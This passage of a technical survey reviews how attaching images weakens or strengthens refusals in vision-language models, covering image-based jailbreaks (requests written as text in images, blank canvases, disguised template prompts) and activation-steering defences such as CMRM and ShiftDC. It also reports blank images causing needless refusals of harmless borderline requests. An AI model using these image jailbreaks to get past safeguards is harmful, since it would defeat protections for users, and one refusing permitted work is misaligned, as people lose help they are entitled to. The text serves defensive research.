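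For example, when the request about hurting people with skis comes with its photograph of a skier, LLaVA-1.5-7B suggests skiing recklessly.

### Suppressed or erased

Gou and colleagues describe the safety behaviour as "suppressed" by the image. The argument is that the weights are the same with and without the image, so if tuning had erased whatever produces refusals, the model would also comply when the request came alone.

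ECSO's final prompt asks for a harmless and ethical answer and describes the photograph in words. With this prompt, LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmless rate on VLSafe was 91.8% without the photograph and 85.6% with it. This drop of about 6 points is far smaller than the original drop of nearly 80, so a short instruction and a caption seem to offset most of the photograph's effect. That would be hard to explain if the model had lost its ability to refuse.

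These results are consistent with the finding that tuning changes the weights and weakens refusals of text. On AdvBench's plain requests, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered only about 3 points more than Vicuna did, which left plenty of refusal behaviour for an image to suppress. The two test sets differ, so the figures cannot strictly be added together, but for plain requests the image effect is clearly larger than the tuning effect. But Lee and colleagues found that tuning raised the text-only ASR by 44 points, mostly on jailbreak prompts.

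The image effect may also be partly a product of tuning. Vicuna never received an image vector, so it never learned to refuse when one was present. In LLaVA-1.5's second training stage, nearly all the examples with a picture have a helpful answer, while the small text-only part consists of ChatGPT conversations, which probably include some refusals. A model trained on this mixture could learn that a picture means there is a task to complete, while text alone might call for a refusal. The changed weights would then reduce refusals mainly when a picture is present. The VLSafe experiment does not test this hypothesis, but running VLSafe on InstructBLIP, whose language model stays frozen, would be one way to do so. If a photograph lowered InstructBLIP's refusals just as much, the effect would not require changes to the language model's weights.

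The photographs in VLSafe are related to the requests, so its results can't show whether the content of an image matters. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this by attaching the same blank white image to every request. LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR still rose from 37% to 76% on 100 harmful requests, so for this model, at least, the presence of an image is enough to raise ASR. The outcome changed for 39 requests, and in all 39 the model gave a harmful answer only when the blank image was attached. When asked for help with phishing without the image, the model warned that this was illegal and unethical before answering. With the image, it began with "Here is a detailed guide:".

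### When the harm moves into the picture

Pi, Han and colleagues (2024) tested two sizes of LLaVA on six of MM-SafetyBench's scenarios in *MLLM-Protector*, and Gou and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on eight. The table gives the percentage of answers that were harmful when no remedy was applied.

| Study and model | Text only | SD image | OCR image | SD+OCR image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi and colleagues, LLaVA-7B | 12.5 | 17.5 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
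| Pi and colleagues, LLaVA-13B | 17.3 | 17.1 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| Gou and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.1 | 15.0 | 51.9 | 51.2 |

The last two figures in the bottom row differ from the published averages, which are presumably mistakes. Gou and colleagues print average harmless rates of 31.7% for OCR images and 32.1% for SD+OCR images, which would make about 68% of answers harmful. But the harmless rates they report for the eight scenarios average 48.1% and 48.8%, and these averages also match the improvements they report for ECSO.

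Pictures without words hardly changed the failure rate, which fell slightly in two of the three rows. Stable Diffusion (SD) images often fail to convey the harmful request, so this result doesn't show that the models recognized it. When the request is written in the image, the models can read it well enough to follow it, but often don't refuse. Most of the increase in failures therefore depends on the words in the image. The larger LLaVA model did no better than the smaller one.

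Pi and colleagues also looked at how likely the model found harmful and harmless answers, using perplexity. For an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens to a prompt $x$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to the next token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. A perplexity of 2 means that it was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Nobody has to sample or judge any answers for this test. The researchers write the answers, and the model scores them.

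Pi and colleagues created one harmful and one harmless answer for each question in the six scenarios. These are the average perplexities:

| Input | Harmful answer | Harmless answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.93 | 1.24 |
| SD+OCR image | 1.60 | 1.99 |

In all six scenarios, the model favours the harmless answer with text alone and the harmful one with the image, so no single topic drives the result. Small differences in perplexity compound over a whole answer. If both answers were 20 tokens long, these averages would make the harmless one about 7,000 times as likely as the harmful one with text alone. With the image, the harmful one would be about 80 times as likely as the harmless one.

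Most of the reversal comes from the harmless answer becoming much less expected, while the harmful answer becomes only somewhat more expected. This suggests that the model has lost a cue to refuse, more than that the picture has pushed it towards harm. But the benchmark changes the question's wording along with the image, so the test cannot separate the effect of the picture from that of the change in wording. A refusal that mentions hacking is naturally harder to predict when the word "hacking" is missing from the text.

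Pi and colleagues explain the reversal by comparing images to a "foreign language". They cite Kotha and colleagues (2023), who found that language models trained to be safe in English are more vulnerable to attacks in other languages. In the same way, a picture of the words "hack into a bank account" can mean much the same to the VLM as the typed words, but safety training covered only the typed words.

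The comparison fits OCR images well, where the model understands the request but fails to apply its refusals to it. It does not explain VLSafe, where the harmful request is still in plain English and the image adds nothing harmful. It explains the blank canvas even less, since there is no meaning to translate. LLaVA seems to have two separate weaknesses: it often fails to refuse harmful text shown as an image, and it refuses typed harmful requests less often when any image accompanies them.

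### Ten newer models

If images generally lowered refusals, the VLMs of 2025 and 2026 should also refuse less often when an image is attached. Li and colleagues tested ten of these models on 472 harmful requests. For each request, they used three kinds of text: the harmful request itself, an unrelated safe question, and a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. They sent each text with each of seven kinds of image and with no image. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal.

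The table shows refusal rates for the most informative combinations. The ordinary photographs come from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. In the last two columns, the text is the neutral instruction, so only the image is harmful.

| Model | Harmful text, no image | Harmful text, ordinary photograph | Harmful text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful picture | Neutral text, harmful words in image |
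|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 90.9 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 78.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 99.3 | 95.6 | 56.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 99.8 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 88.7 | 97.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.9 | 98.1 | 93.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.5 | 50.8 | 93.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 94.2 | 91.5 | 57.8 | 89.2 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 92.7 | 87.4 | 55.4 | 87.1 |
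| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 89.1 | 99.5 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 77.3 | 67.8 | 10.4 | 61.7 |

The first two columns are close to a repeat of the VLSafe experiment, but the earlier result did not recur. Adding an ordinary photograph to a harmful request raised the refusal rate by 2.4 points on average, and the largest drop for any model was 1.9 points. Five of the ten models refused more than 90% of the harmful requests under every image condition, including blank canvases, random noise and pictures of the request itself.

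Harmful pictures still made some models refuse less often. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9%, and in about half of the cases where it switched to complying, it mentioned the image first. Li and colleagues suggest that the picture gives the model a different way to frame the request. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's refusal rate fell by almost as much, from 79.2% to 67.8%, although the paper does not list it as an exception. Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often when any image was attached.

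Li and colleagues kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. If anything, this should exaggerate any drop in refusals when an image is added. But it also means that most of the requests are blatant, and an image that weakened refusals only slightly might not change the answer to a blatant request. The results rule out a collapse like LLaVA's on such requests but are weaker evidence about milder ones.

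### Noticing harm that only the image shows

The last two columns of the table show how often models refused when the harm was in the image and the text did not mention it. Refusal rates ranged from 10.4% to 93.4% with harmful pictures and from 61.7% to 100% with harmful words written in the image. Every model refused more often when the harm was written out. Writing a request in an image was an effective way around LLaVA's refusals, but most of these newer models apparently read the words and treat them much as they would treat typed text.

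Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends on how much harmful text the image reveals. The gap is probably somewhat smaller than it looks, because most of the harmful pictures come from MM-SafetyBench and may not show the harmful intention. Also, the GPT-4o judge's prompt includes the question and answer but not the image, so the judge has to infer from the answer alone whether the steps it lists are harmful. The 42% of InternVL3.5-8B's answers that were not refusals were therefore not necessarily all harmful.

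A model should usually answer a safe question that has nothing to do with the attached picture, so refusals here are errors. With a harmful picture, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that harmful images rarely trigger refusals by themselves. Some of the refusals have little to do with harm in the picture, because ordinary photographs caused about as many. Qwen3-VL-2B refused 6.1% of the safe questions with no image, 37.1% with an ordinary photograph and 41.6% with a harmful picture. Gemma-4-31B refused 1.8%, 19.2% and 17.4% in the same three conditions.

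These results depend on keeping the harm out of the text, which many multimodal safety tests fail to do. If a question already describes the dangerous thing in the picture, a model can refuse based on the question alone, so its score does not show whether it understands harmful images. Hu, Liu and colleagues called this visual leakage and built VLSBench (2024) with questions that do not give away the harm in the image. VLSafe's questions give it away completely. This is not a problem for the experiment by Gou and colleagues, who needed harmful text so that they could add and remove the photograph, but a high score on VLSafe would not show that a VLM can recognise a dangerous picture.

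### A blank image can make a model stricter

Zhang and colleagues tested milder requests, where a small change in strictness should be easiest to see. They used 100 neutral instructions, along with 100 harmful requests and 100 "borderline" requests, which sound harmful but are harmless, from the benchmark OR-Bench. They sent each request with and without a blank canvas to four company-hosted models, and ran a similar comparison on several open models.

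The table shows how the canvas changed the percentage of borderline harmless requests each model refused and the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Model | Harmless requests refused, without → with canvas | Harmful answers (ASR), without → with canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
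| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53 → 82 | 2 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38 → 37 | 4 → 7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48 → 55 | 5 → 2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 4 → 2 | 48 → 81 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10 → 2 | 37 → 76 |

On three of the four hosted models, the blank image raised refusals of borderline requests by 23 to 51 points. Some passages of the paper say that all four became stricter, but Gemini 2.5 Flash did not. Refusals of neutral instructions barely changed, except on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, where they rose from 1% to 14%. The first set of borderline requests covered only deception and harassment, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on the three affected models with 300 requests from ten categories, and refusals rose by 35 to 52 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 158 of the 300 requests only when the image was attached, and just one only when it was absent.

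The stricter models did produce fewer harmful answers with the canvas, but this reduction was smaller than the rise in refusals of harmless requests. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 29 percentage points more of the harmless borderline requests, while its rate of harmful answers was only 2% without the canvas. On a harder set of harmful requests, the canvas cut its ASR from 17% to 7%. All ten answers that changed had started with a refusal and then given the harmful content anyway; with the canvas, the model refused and did not go on to give it. When Zhang and colleagues disguised the same requests as computer code, the ASR was 63% without the canvas and 73% with it, although a difference of that size could be chance.

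Zhang and colleagues found that input length does not explain the increase in refusals. Adding about 2,300 tokens of irrelevant text left Qwen3-VL-8B's refusal rate at 54%, while a canvas that took up as many tokens raised it to 86%. Telling the models that the image was a meaningless placeholder reduced the increase by only 6 to 12 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 percentage points higher with a black canvas than with a white one, and Qwen3-VL-8B refused more often with larger canvases.

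Attaching the canvas did not change how often Gemini 2.5 Flash refused, but mentioning an attachment in the system message did, even with no image in the prompt. A message calling "any file attached" a placeholder raised refusals by 16 points compared with one that only told the model to respond to the text.

A model could reasonably be more careful with images if people attach them more often to risky requests. Zhang and colleagues cannot check from outside whether people do. But such caution should not depend on the colour of a blank image.

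### One effect with two directions

Together, the results are easier to understand as a change in the refusal threshold than as a loss of safety. With the blank canvas attached, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered more of both the harmful and the harmless requests. Its $d'$, a rough measure of how well a model separates the two, fell from 1.61 to 1.35 when each harmful answer is counted as an unsafe request answered. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size with 100 requests of each kind. GPT-4o mini answered fewer requests of both kinds with the canvas attached.

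A moved threshold also explains why the two 2026 studies seem to disagree about Qwen3-VL-8B. Li and colleagues found that a blank image barely changed its behaviour: refusals of harmful text rose from 97.0% to 98.5%, and refusals of safe questions from 2.0% to 5.3%. Zhang and colleagues also found small changes on clearly harmless and clearly harmful requests, but a 29-point jump on borderline ones, so a test made up of obvious cases will miss most of the effect.

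Attaching an image lowers refusals in LLaVA-1.5-7B, as two groups found using different requests and images, and in Pixtral-12B, but this does not hold for VLMs in general. Qwen-VL-Chat, the exception in Gou and colleagues' results, was an early sign that the effect depends on the model. Among newer models, images can raise refusals, lower them or have little effect, even within the same family. For example, the canvas barely changed how often Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused borderline requests, but it made the model's successor, Qwen3-VL-8B, refuse them much more often.

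Safety training with images is a plausible reason. LLaVA's training data paired pictures almost entirely with helpful answers, whereas a developer that trains a VLM to refuse harmful image requests may teach it to associate pictures with refusals. However, new releases also change the image encoder and the rest of the training data, and Zhang and colleagues could not tell which change was responsible. Their rough ranking of how carefully developers had aligned each model did not predict the result either. Four open models with the same rank ranged from no change to an increase of 32 points.

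A remedy that removes the image can make one model safer and another less safe. Removing the canvas cuts harmful answers from 76% to 37% on LLaVA-1.5-7B but raises them from 0% to 18% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

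## How images shift the model's internal activations, and attempts to reverse the shift

A user who attaches an image usually needs the model to look at it, so removing the image is a costly way to restore refusals. Several groups have tried to keep the image and undo its effect on refusals inside the network. They work on the activation at the last token of the prompt, because the model predicts the first word of its answer from it. Write $h_\ell(x)$ for that activation at layer $\ell$ when the model receives the text $x$ alone, and $h_\ell(x, v)$ when it also receives the image $v$. The shift is the difference:

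$$\Delta h_\ell = h_\ell(x, v) - h_\ell(x)$$

Each activation in LLaVA-1.5-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers, but two are enough to illustrate the shift. Suppose the first number measures how safe the request looks to the model, which refuses whenever that number is below zero, and the second represents what is in the picture. A harmful request sent as text has the activation $(-2, 1)$, so the model refuses. Attaching a photograph changes the activation to $(1, 5)$, and the model complies. The shift is the difference between the two activations, $(3, 4)$, which has length 5.

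Subtracting the whole shift returns the activation to $(-2, 1)$, so the model refuses again but loses the picture. Subtracting only $(3, 0)$ gives $(-2, 5)$, so the model refuses and keeps the picture. Subtracting a vector of length 5 in a random direction would probably neither restore the refusal nor remove the picture. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given one, so the subtraction would typically change the first number by only about 0.06.

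If an image added the same vector to the model's activations for every request, harmful or harmless, the effect would be to move the refusal threshold. LLaVA-1.5-7B behaved roughly this way with a blank canvas. But an image could also make the activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap, and subtracting a fixed vector would not separate them again.

### CMRM: the effect of a picture that shows nothing

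*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CMRM (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation), which estimates the shift using a meaningless image, such as a blank one. In the paper's tests, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.5% of VLSafe's requests with the original photographs, 56.9% with a blank image and 1.9% with text alone. Because a blank image raises the unsafe rate nearly as much as the photographs do, CMRM can use it to estimate the unwanted part of the shift without including any useful image content.

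For each request, CMRM records the last-token activation at every layer twice, once with the text alone and once with the text and a meaningless image $v_0$. It then runs the real request and adds the difference:

$$h^*_\ell = h_\ell(x, v) + \alpha\,[h_\ell(x) - h_\ell(x, v_0)]$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. In the two-dimensional example, if a blank image moves the text-only request from $(-2, 1)$ to $(0, 2)$, the bracket is $(-2, -1)$. With $\alpha = 1$, the correction moves the request with the photograph from $(1, 5)$ to $(-1, 4)$, so the model refuses the request while retaining most of the information from the photograph.

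This is the sample-level version. A dataset-level version needs less computation because it computes the differences only once, on a set of example requests, and uses principal component analysis to reduce them to one direction per layer. Principal component analysis is a slightly odd choice here, because it usually subtracts the average and then finds the direction in which the examples vary most. If the shift is common to all the examples, the average itself is the better measure of it.

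The paper also prints the final step with the wrong sign. It defines the vector as text-only minus blank image and then subtracts it, which in the example would move the request to $(3, 6)$, further from refusal. This looks like a misprint, because the paper's earlier derivation adds the vector and the reported activations move towards the text-only ones.

Liu and colleagues got the best results by changing all 32 layers. With the dataset-level version, this left 4.3% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers unsafe, compared with 16.9% when they changed only layers 5 to 24. In the main results on VLSafe's original photographs, the dataset-level version reduced the unsafe rate from 61.5% to 5.4%, and the sample-level version reduced it to 3.2%. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, fell by about 2 points.

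Some answers counted as safe are not refusals. When asked how to hurt people with skis, LLaVA-1.5-7B with sample-level CMRM at $\alpha = 1$ replied that it was not sure what the user meant. At $\alpha = 0.7$ it declined properly. With dataset-level CMRM at $\alpha = 2$ it produced only "I am not sure about something". All three answers count as safe, so some of the measured improvement could reflect confusion rather than refusal. On jailbreak prompts paired with photographs, sample-level CMRM lowered the unsafe rate to 4.6%, compared with 12.7% for the same prompts as text. If CMRM only cancelled the effect of the image, the rate should have stayed near 12.7%.

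### ShiftDC: removing only the part that looks safe

In *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue that part of the activation shift caused by an image points in the direction that separates safe requests from unsafe ones. As a result, the model represents a harmful request as safer than it is. Their method, ShiftDC, removes that part of the shift and leaves the rest.

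Zou and colleagues computed the safety direction $s_\ell$ from text. They took 160 unsafe requests from the eight clearly harmful scenarios of MM-SafetyBench and 160 safe ones from LLaVA's training data, and replaced each image with a caption that the VLM wrote taking the request into account. They then subtracted the average activation for the unsafe requests from the average for the safe ones. The direction needs to be computed only once per model.

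At run time the model first captions the user's image. ShiftDC records the activation for the request with the caption $c$, then the activation for the request with the image, and takes the difference $m_\ell = h_\ell(x, v) - h_\ell(x, c)$. It subtracts the part of $m_\ell$ that lies along the safety direction:

$$\hat h_\ell = h_\ell(x, v) - \frac{m_\ell \cdot s_\ell}{\lVert s_\ell \rVert^2}\, s_\ell$$

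If the captioned request in the example sits at $(-2, 3)$ and the safety direction is $(1, 0)$, then $m_\ell$ is $(3, 2)$, the part along the safety direction is $(3, 0)$, and the request ends up at $(-2, 5)$. Its first coordinate now equals that of the captioned request. The components along the safety direction always match, because taking the dot product of both sides of the formula with $s_\ell$ gives $\hat h_\ell \cdot s_\ell = h_\ell(x, c) \cdot s_\ell$. ShiftDC therefore makes a request look exactly as safe as its captioned version. If the caption leaves out whatever made the picture dangerous, the correction won't account for it.

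ShiftDC corrects the activations from a middle layer through the last. Starting at the first layer gave the worst results, perhaps because early layers do not yet have a clear direction for safety. Correcting only the last ten layers also worked poorly. CMRM worked best when it changed every layer, so the two papers' results conflict on the early layers, though the methods subtract different things.

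Zou and colleagues support their account with linear classifiers that predict from an activation whether a request is safe. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4, classifiers trained and tested on captioned requests were right about 90% of the time. On the same kinds of request with images, they labelled about 95% of the safe requests and 70% of the unsafe ones as safe, which is consistent with a shift towards safety. The cosine similarity between the shift and the safety direction was above 0.7 for attacks that succeeded and below 0.2 for attacks that failed.

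Their classifiers trained on the requests with images reached only about 65% accuracy, which a common shift does not explain well. Such a shift would leave safe and unsafe requests as far apart as before, so a newly trained classifier would find the new boundary. The images therefore seem to have made safe and unsafe requests less distinct, as well as shifting their activations. ShiftDC can still separate the requests afterwards because it adds new information from the captions.

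ShiftDC greatly increased refusals where the model already refuses harmful text. On the OCR images of the eight clearly harmful scenarios, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average attack success rate fell from 53% to 10%. It stayed at 95% or above in four of the five scenarios about professional advice and politics. The model rarely refuses those requests as text, so ShiftDC had few refusals to restore. Zou and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, so confused answers count as successful attacks here but as safe in the CMRM results.

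### Risk Awareness Injection: a danger signal that is too weak

*Risk Awareness Injection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation of the problem and proposes an additive remedy. On this account, the visual tokens (the projector's image vectors) carry too weak a sign of danger to trigger a refusal. Wang and colleagues compared Qwen2-VL's visual tokens with the model's own vectors for words such as "violence" and "fraud". The similarity was lower in attacks that succeeded than in attacks that failed, and this gap was small in the early layers and widened with depth.

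Those word vectors come from the model's input vocabulary, and activations in deep layers need not resemble them. Falling similarity with depth is therefore weak evidence that the model stops representing the danger. The difference between successful and failed attacks is stronger evidence, but it is only a correlation.

The method takes the input vectors $u_k$ of nine risk words. For each visual token $h_v$ it computes the cosine similarity $s_{v,k}$ with each word and, wherever this exceeds a threshold $\tau$, adds a little of that word's direction:

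$$h'_v = h_v + \sum_{k:\, s_{v,k} > \tau} s_{v,k}\, \frac{u_k}{\lVert u_k \rVert}$$

The method injects the signal into visual tokens once, before the first layer, and leaves the text tokens unchanged. In Wang and colleagues' tests, changing 0.5% to 1% of the visual tokens was enough, and injecting the signal at deeper layers made the model worse at perceiving images.

For example, a token with a similarity of 0.08 to "fraud" is given a vector of length 0.08 pointing towards "fraud". If the token's own vector has length 1, its similarity to the word roughly doubles, to 0.16. If it has length 10, the similarity rises only to 0.088. The same formula could therefore be a strong intervention in one model and a negligible one in another.

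The formula can only amplify an existing signal, so it suits requests whose harmful content is in the image. It should do little for a harmful text request paired with a blank image. Yet Wang and colleagues report that it cut Qwen3-VL-8B's attack success rate from 48.3% to 8.2% on template jailbreaks, a type of disguised text request, sent with blank images. The threshold may let through tokens unrelated to danger, in which case the method would work for a different reason than the one proposed.

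The evaluation also makes the injection's contribution hard to judge. Wang and colleagues ran the models with a system prompt that lists six kinds of unsafe content to refuse, so the results reflect the injection combined with a strict prompt. LLaVA-1.6-7B's average attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from 49.4% to 3.6%.

The comparison with ShiftDC in the Risk Awareness Injection paper is not usable. In the MM-SafetyBench tables, ShiftDC's attack success rate is 30% of the undefended model's in category after category, to within rounding, and each of the other rival defences has its own fixed ratio to the undefended model. In real measurements, these ratios would vary between categories. On DeepSeek-VL-7B, even Risk Awareness Injection's rate is a constant 15.3% of the undefended model's.

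### A test against random directions

Disturbing a network's activations in any direction might break an attack, so a rise in refusals does not by itself show that a method has found the right vector. In *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) tested this by also subtracting random vectors of the same length. They used three layers in each of five VLMs (LLaVA-1.5 in two sizes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B), making 15 combinations or "cells". The attacks were image-based jailbreaks from FigStep, MM-SafetyBench, HADES and JailBreakV.

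They first measured the shift that harmless images cause and averaged its direction over many prompts. Calling that average direction $\hat u$, and writing $\Delta h^B$ for the shift a harmless image causes on the prompt being tested, the intervention at one layer is

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell(x, v) - \lVert \Delta h^B_\ell(x) \rVert\, \hat u_\ell$$

In the two-dimensional example, suppose this shift also has length 5 and the average direction is $(0.8, 0.6)$. The formula subtracts $(4, 3)$ and moves the request from $(1, 5)$ to $(-3, 2)$. Finding the direction doesn't require any jailbreak images.

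The table shows the result at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, on 63 prompts that Yin and colleagues had not used to find it.

| Condition | Share of prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Text only | 1.000 |
| With jailbreak image | 0.159 |
| With image, image direction subtracted | 0.619 |
| With image, random direction subtracted | 0.159 |

The random vector changed nothing, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the effect. Subtracting the image direction significantly outperformed the random control in 13 of the 15 cells, or 11 after correction for multiple comparisons. The two cells that were not significant even before correction were at early layers, and their differences were in the same direction as the others. The gain grew with depth in every model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was 6 points at layer 8, 46 at layer 16 and 69 at layer 24.

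This is the best evidence so far that the shift helps cause the loss of refusals. Earlier papers mostly showed that the two occur together. The results also suggest that the shift is similar across prompts and images. In all 15 cells, attaching an image moved every prompt's activations in broadly the same direction, and jailbreak images moved them in nearly the same direction as harmless ones (a cosine of 0.95 at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, and at least 0.75 everywhere).

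That common direction partly aligns with the direction separating refused from answered text prompts. Yin and colleagues found a positive cosine between the two in every cell, 0.35 on average, so about 12% of the shift's squared length (the square of the cosine) lies along the refusal direction. ShiftDC's claim that the shift has a safety component therefore seems right, though most of the shift lies in other directions.

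Yin and colleagues go further and argue that jailbreak images differ from harmless ones mainly in how far they push activations along the common direction, but their own classifier results suggest otherwise. Position along that direction separated the two kinds of image only weakly, with an average score of 0.66 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Classifiers using the whole activation scored about 0.99, and removing the common direction barely lowered this, so most of the information that distinguishes jailbreak images must lie outside that direction.

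### What the refusal rates leave out

The text-only refusal rate is 1.000 because Yin and colleagues kept only prompts that the model had refused as text, so it does not measure how reliably LLaVA refuses harmful text in general. This selection also exaggerates the damage from images, because any change to the prompts, even a rewording, can only lower a rate that starts at 1.000. The comparison with random vectors avoids this problem because both interventions were tested on the same prompts.

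The results depend on how refusals are counted. Yin and colleagues' main results come from matching keywords at the very start of each answer. As a check, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judge whether each answer refused or complied. With images attached and no intervention, the models' refusal rates ranged from 0.11 to 0.32 by keyword matching and from 0.81 to 0.95 by the judge's count. The average gain from subtracting the image direction shrank from 0.41 to 0.08 under the judge's count.

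Yin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure changes the size of the effect but not their main claims. This is fair for the claim about direction, since the image direction still beat the random one in 13 cells, though not the same 13. But whether the method is worth using depends mostly on whether the effect is 41 points or 8. If the judge is right, the models were already deflecting most of these attacks in words the keyword list did not include, and the intervention largely replaced soft refusals with a stock phrase.

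However, the judge may label too many answers safe. Rates above 0.81 are hard to reconcile with other tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B, in which more than half of the answers to OCR images were harmful. The CMRM paper, which used the same judge model with a different prompt, found 61.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers on VLSafe unsafe. The true gain probably lies between the two figures, and human labels on a few hundred answers would narrow the range.

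Even the keyword result for LLaVA-1.5-7B is unstable. Subtracting the same direction at the same layer gave a refusal rate of 0.619 in the main test, 0.349 in a comparison of several methods and 0.325 in a test of different strengths. Yin and colleagues attribute the 0.349 to including prompts that had helped set the direction, but this explanation is not convincing because including such prompts would normally improve a method's score. The gains were also small on the hardest benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, where refusals across all cells rose from 4.6% to 22.0%.

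### No method is best on every model

Yin and colleagues compared the image direction with three alternatives. They call two of these "CMRM-like" and "ShiftDC-like", but the names are misleading. The "CMRM-like" method subtracts the direction that separates refused from answered text prompts, whereas CMRM contrasts text with a meaningless image and is closer to the image direction. The "ShiftDC-like" method subtracts the difference between the shifts that jailbreak and harmless images cause, whereas ShiftDC uses captions and a direction learned from text. The results are therefore weak evidence about either published method.

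The remaining alternative is to instruct the model to ignore the image, without using any vectors. The instruction has a plain version and an emphatic one, and the table includes only the emphatic one. The table gives keyword refusal rates, in percent, at the latest layer tested in each model.

| Model | No defence | Image direction | Text refusal direction | Jailbreak minus harmless shift | Instruction | Random |
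|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.5 | 52.3 | 33.8 | 70.8 | 27.7 | 15.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 21.5 | 36.9 | 47.7 | 76.9 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.3 | 64.6 | 44.6 | 50.8 | 66.2 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 20.8 | 43.8 | 52.1 | 89.6 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Pixtral-12B | 21.3 | 74.5 | 68.1 | 53.2 | 76.6 | 23.4 |

Subtracting the difference between jailbreak and harmless shifts works best on three models, but not on Qwen2.5-VL-7B or Pixtral-12B. Averaged over all 15 cells, the emphatic instruction raised refusals by 27 points, compared with 22 for the image direction, the most effective vector. The instruction's wording matters a great deal, since the plain version had almost no effect on Pixtral-12B.

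The instruction does not seem to work by making models ignore the image. Pixtral-12B answered 65% of a set of picture questions correctly without the instruction, 61% with it, and 24% with no image. If the accuracy test used the emphatic wording, the model was still using the image and the instruction made it more cautious.

A direction found in one model probably won't work in another. LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B have activations with the same number of dimensions, so the image direction from each can be tried in the other. The two directions were almost at right angles, and neither restored refusals in the other model. There is no reason to expect separately trained networks to use the same coordinates. Finding a new direction takes minutes on one GPU, but it requires access to the model's activations, which users of a company-hosted model don't have.

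### Harmless requests

Subtracting the image direction barely affected how well the models answered questions about pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy at layer 16 fell from 42.9% to 41.8%, compared with 21.4% with no image, so the direction does not hold much of the picture's content. These tests are in doubt, however, because the accuracies for the image direction and the text refusal direction are identical in every cell, on both sets of questions, although the two vectors are different. The audit may have tested one of them twice.

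Multiple-choice accuracy also does not show whether a model has begun to refuse harmless requests. Subtracting the same direction for every request acts much like moving the refusal threshold back, so the model refuses more harmless requests too. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this as a critical problem for methods that push activations towards refusal. Its method, NullSteer, identifies the directions in which activations from harmless requests lie, then allows changes only at right angles to them. This should leave the activations for harmless requests unchanged, while moving those for harmful requests towards refusal if they have components outside those directions.

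ShiftDC has some built-in protection against false alarms, because it should barely move the activations of a harmless request whose caption also looks harmless. By contrast, Zou and colleagues found that defensive prompts telling the model to check the image for danger pushed both safe and unsafe requests towards the unsafe side in most layers. When they tested ShiftDC by asking the VLMs to classify ordinary picture questions as harmful or not, false alarms rose by at most 1.6 points. They did not test borderline questions, which are more sensitive to a moved threshold.

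The correction might reduce refusals in some newer models. A blank image makes Qwen3-VL-8B refuse more borderline requests, so its image shift may point towards refusal. Subtracting that shift could reduce needless refusals but also lead to more harmful answers. None of the audit's five models is known to become stricter when an image is attached.

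## Retraining the model to refuse again

A developer who controls a model's weights can retrain it instead of correcting its activations at every request. If training weakened the refusals, more training on harmful requests with pictures, paired with safe answers, might restore them. Retraining adds no computation when the model answers, but it needs suitable data and can damage the model's other abilities. Pi and colleagues tried retraining, and when it failed they designed MLLM-Protector to avoid it. Zong and colleagues used a much smaller dataset and reported large safety gains with almost no damage to the model's other abilities.

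### A failed attempt

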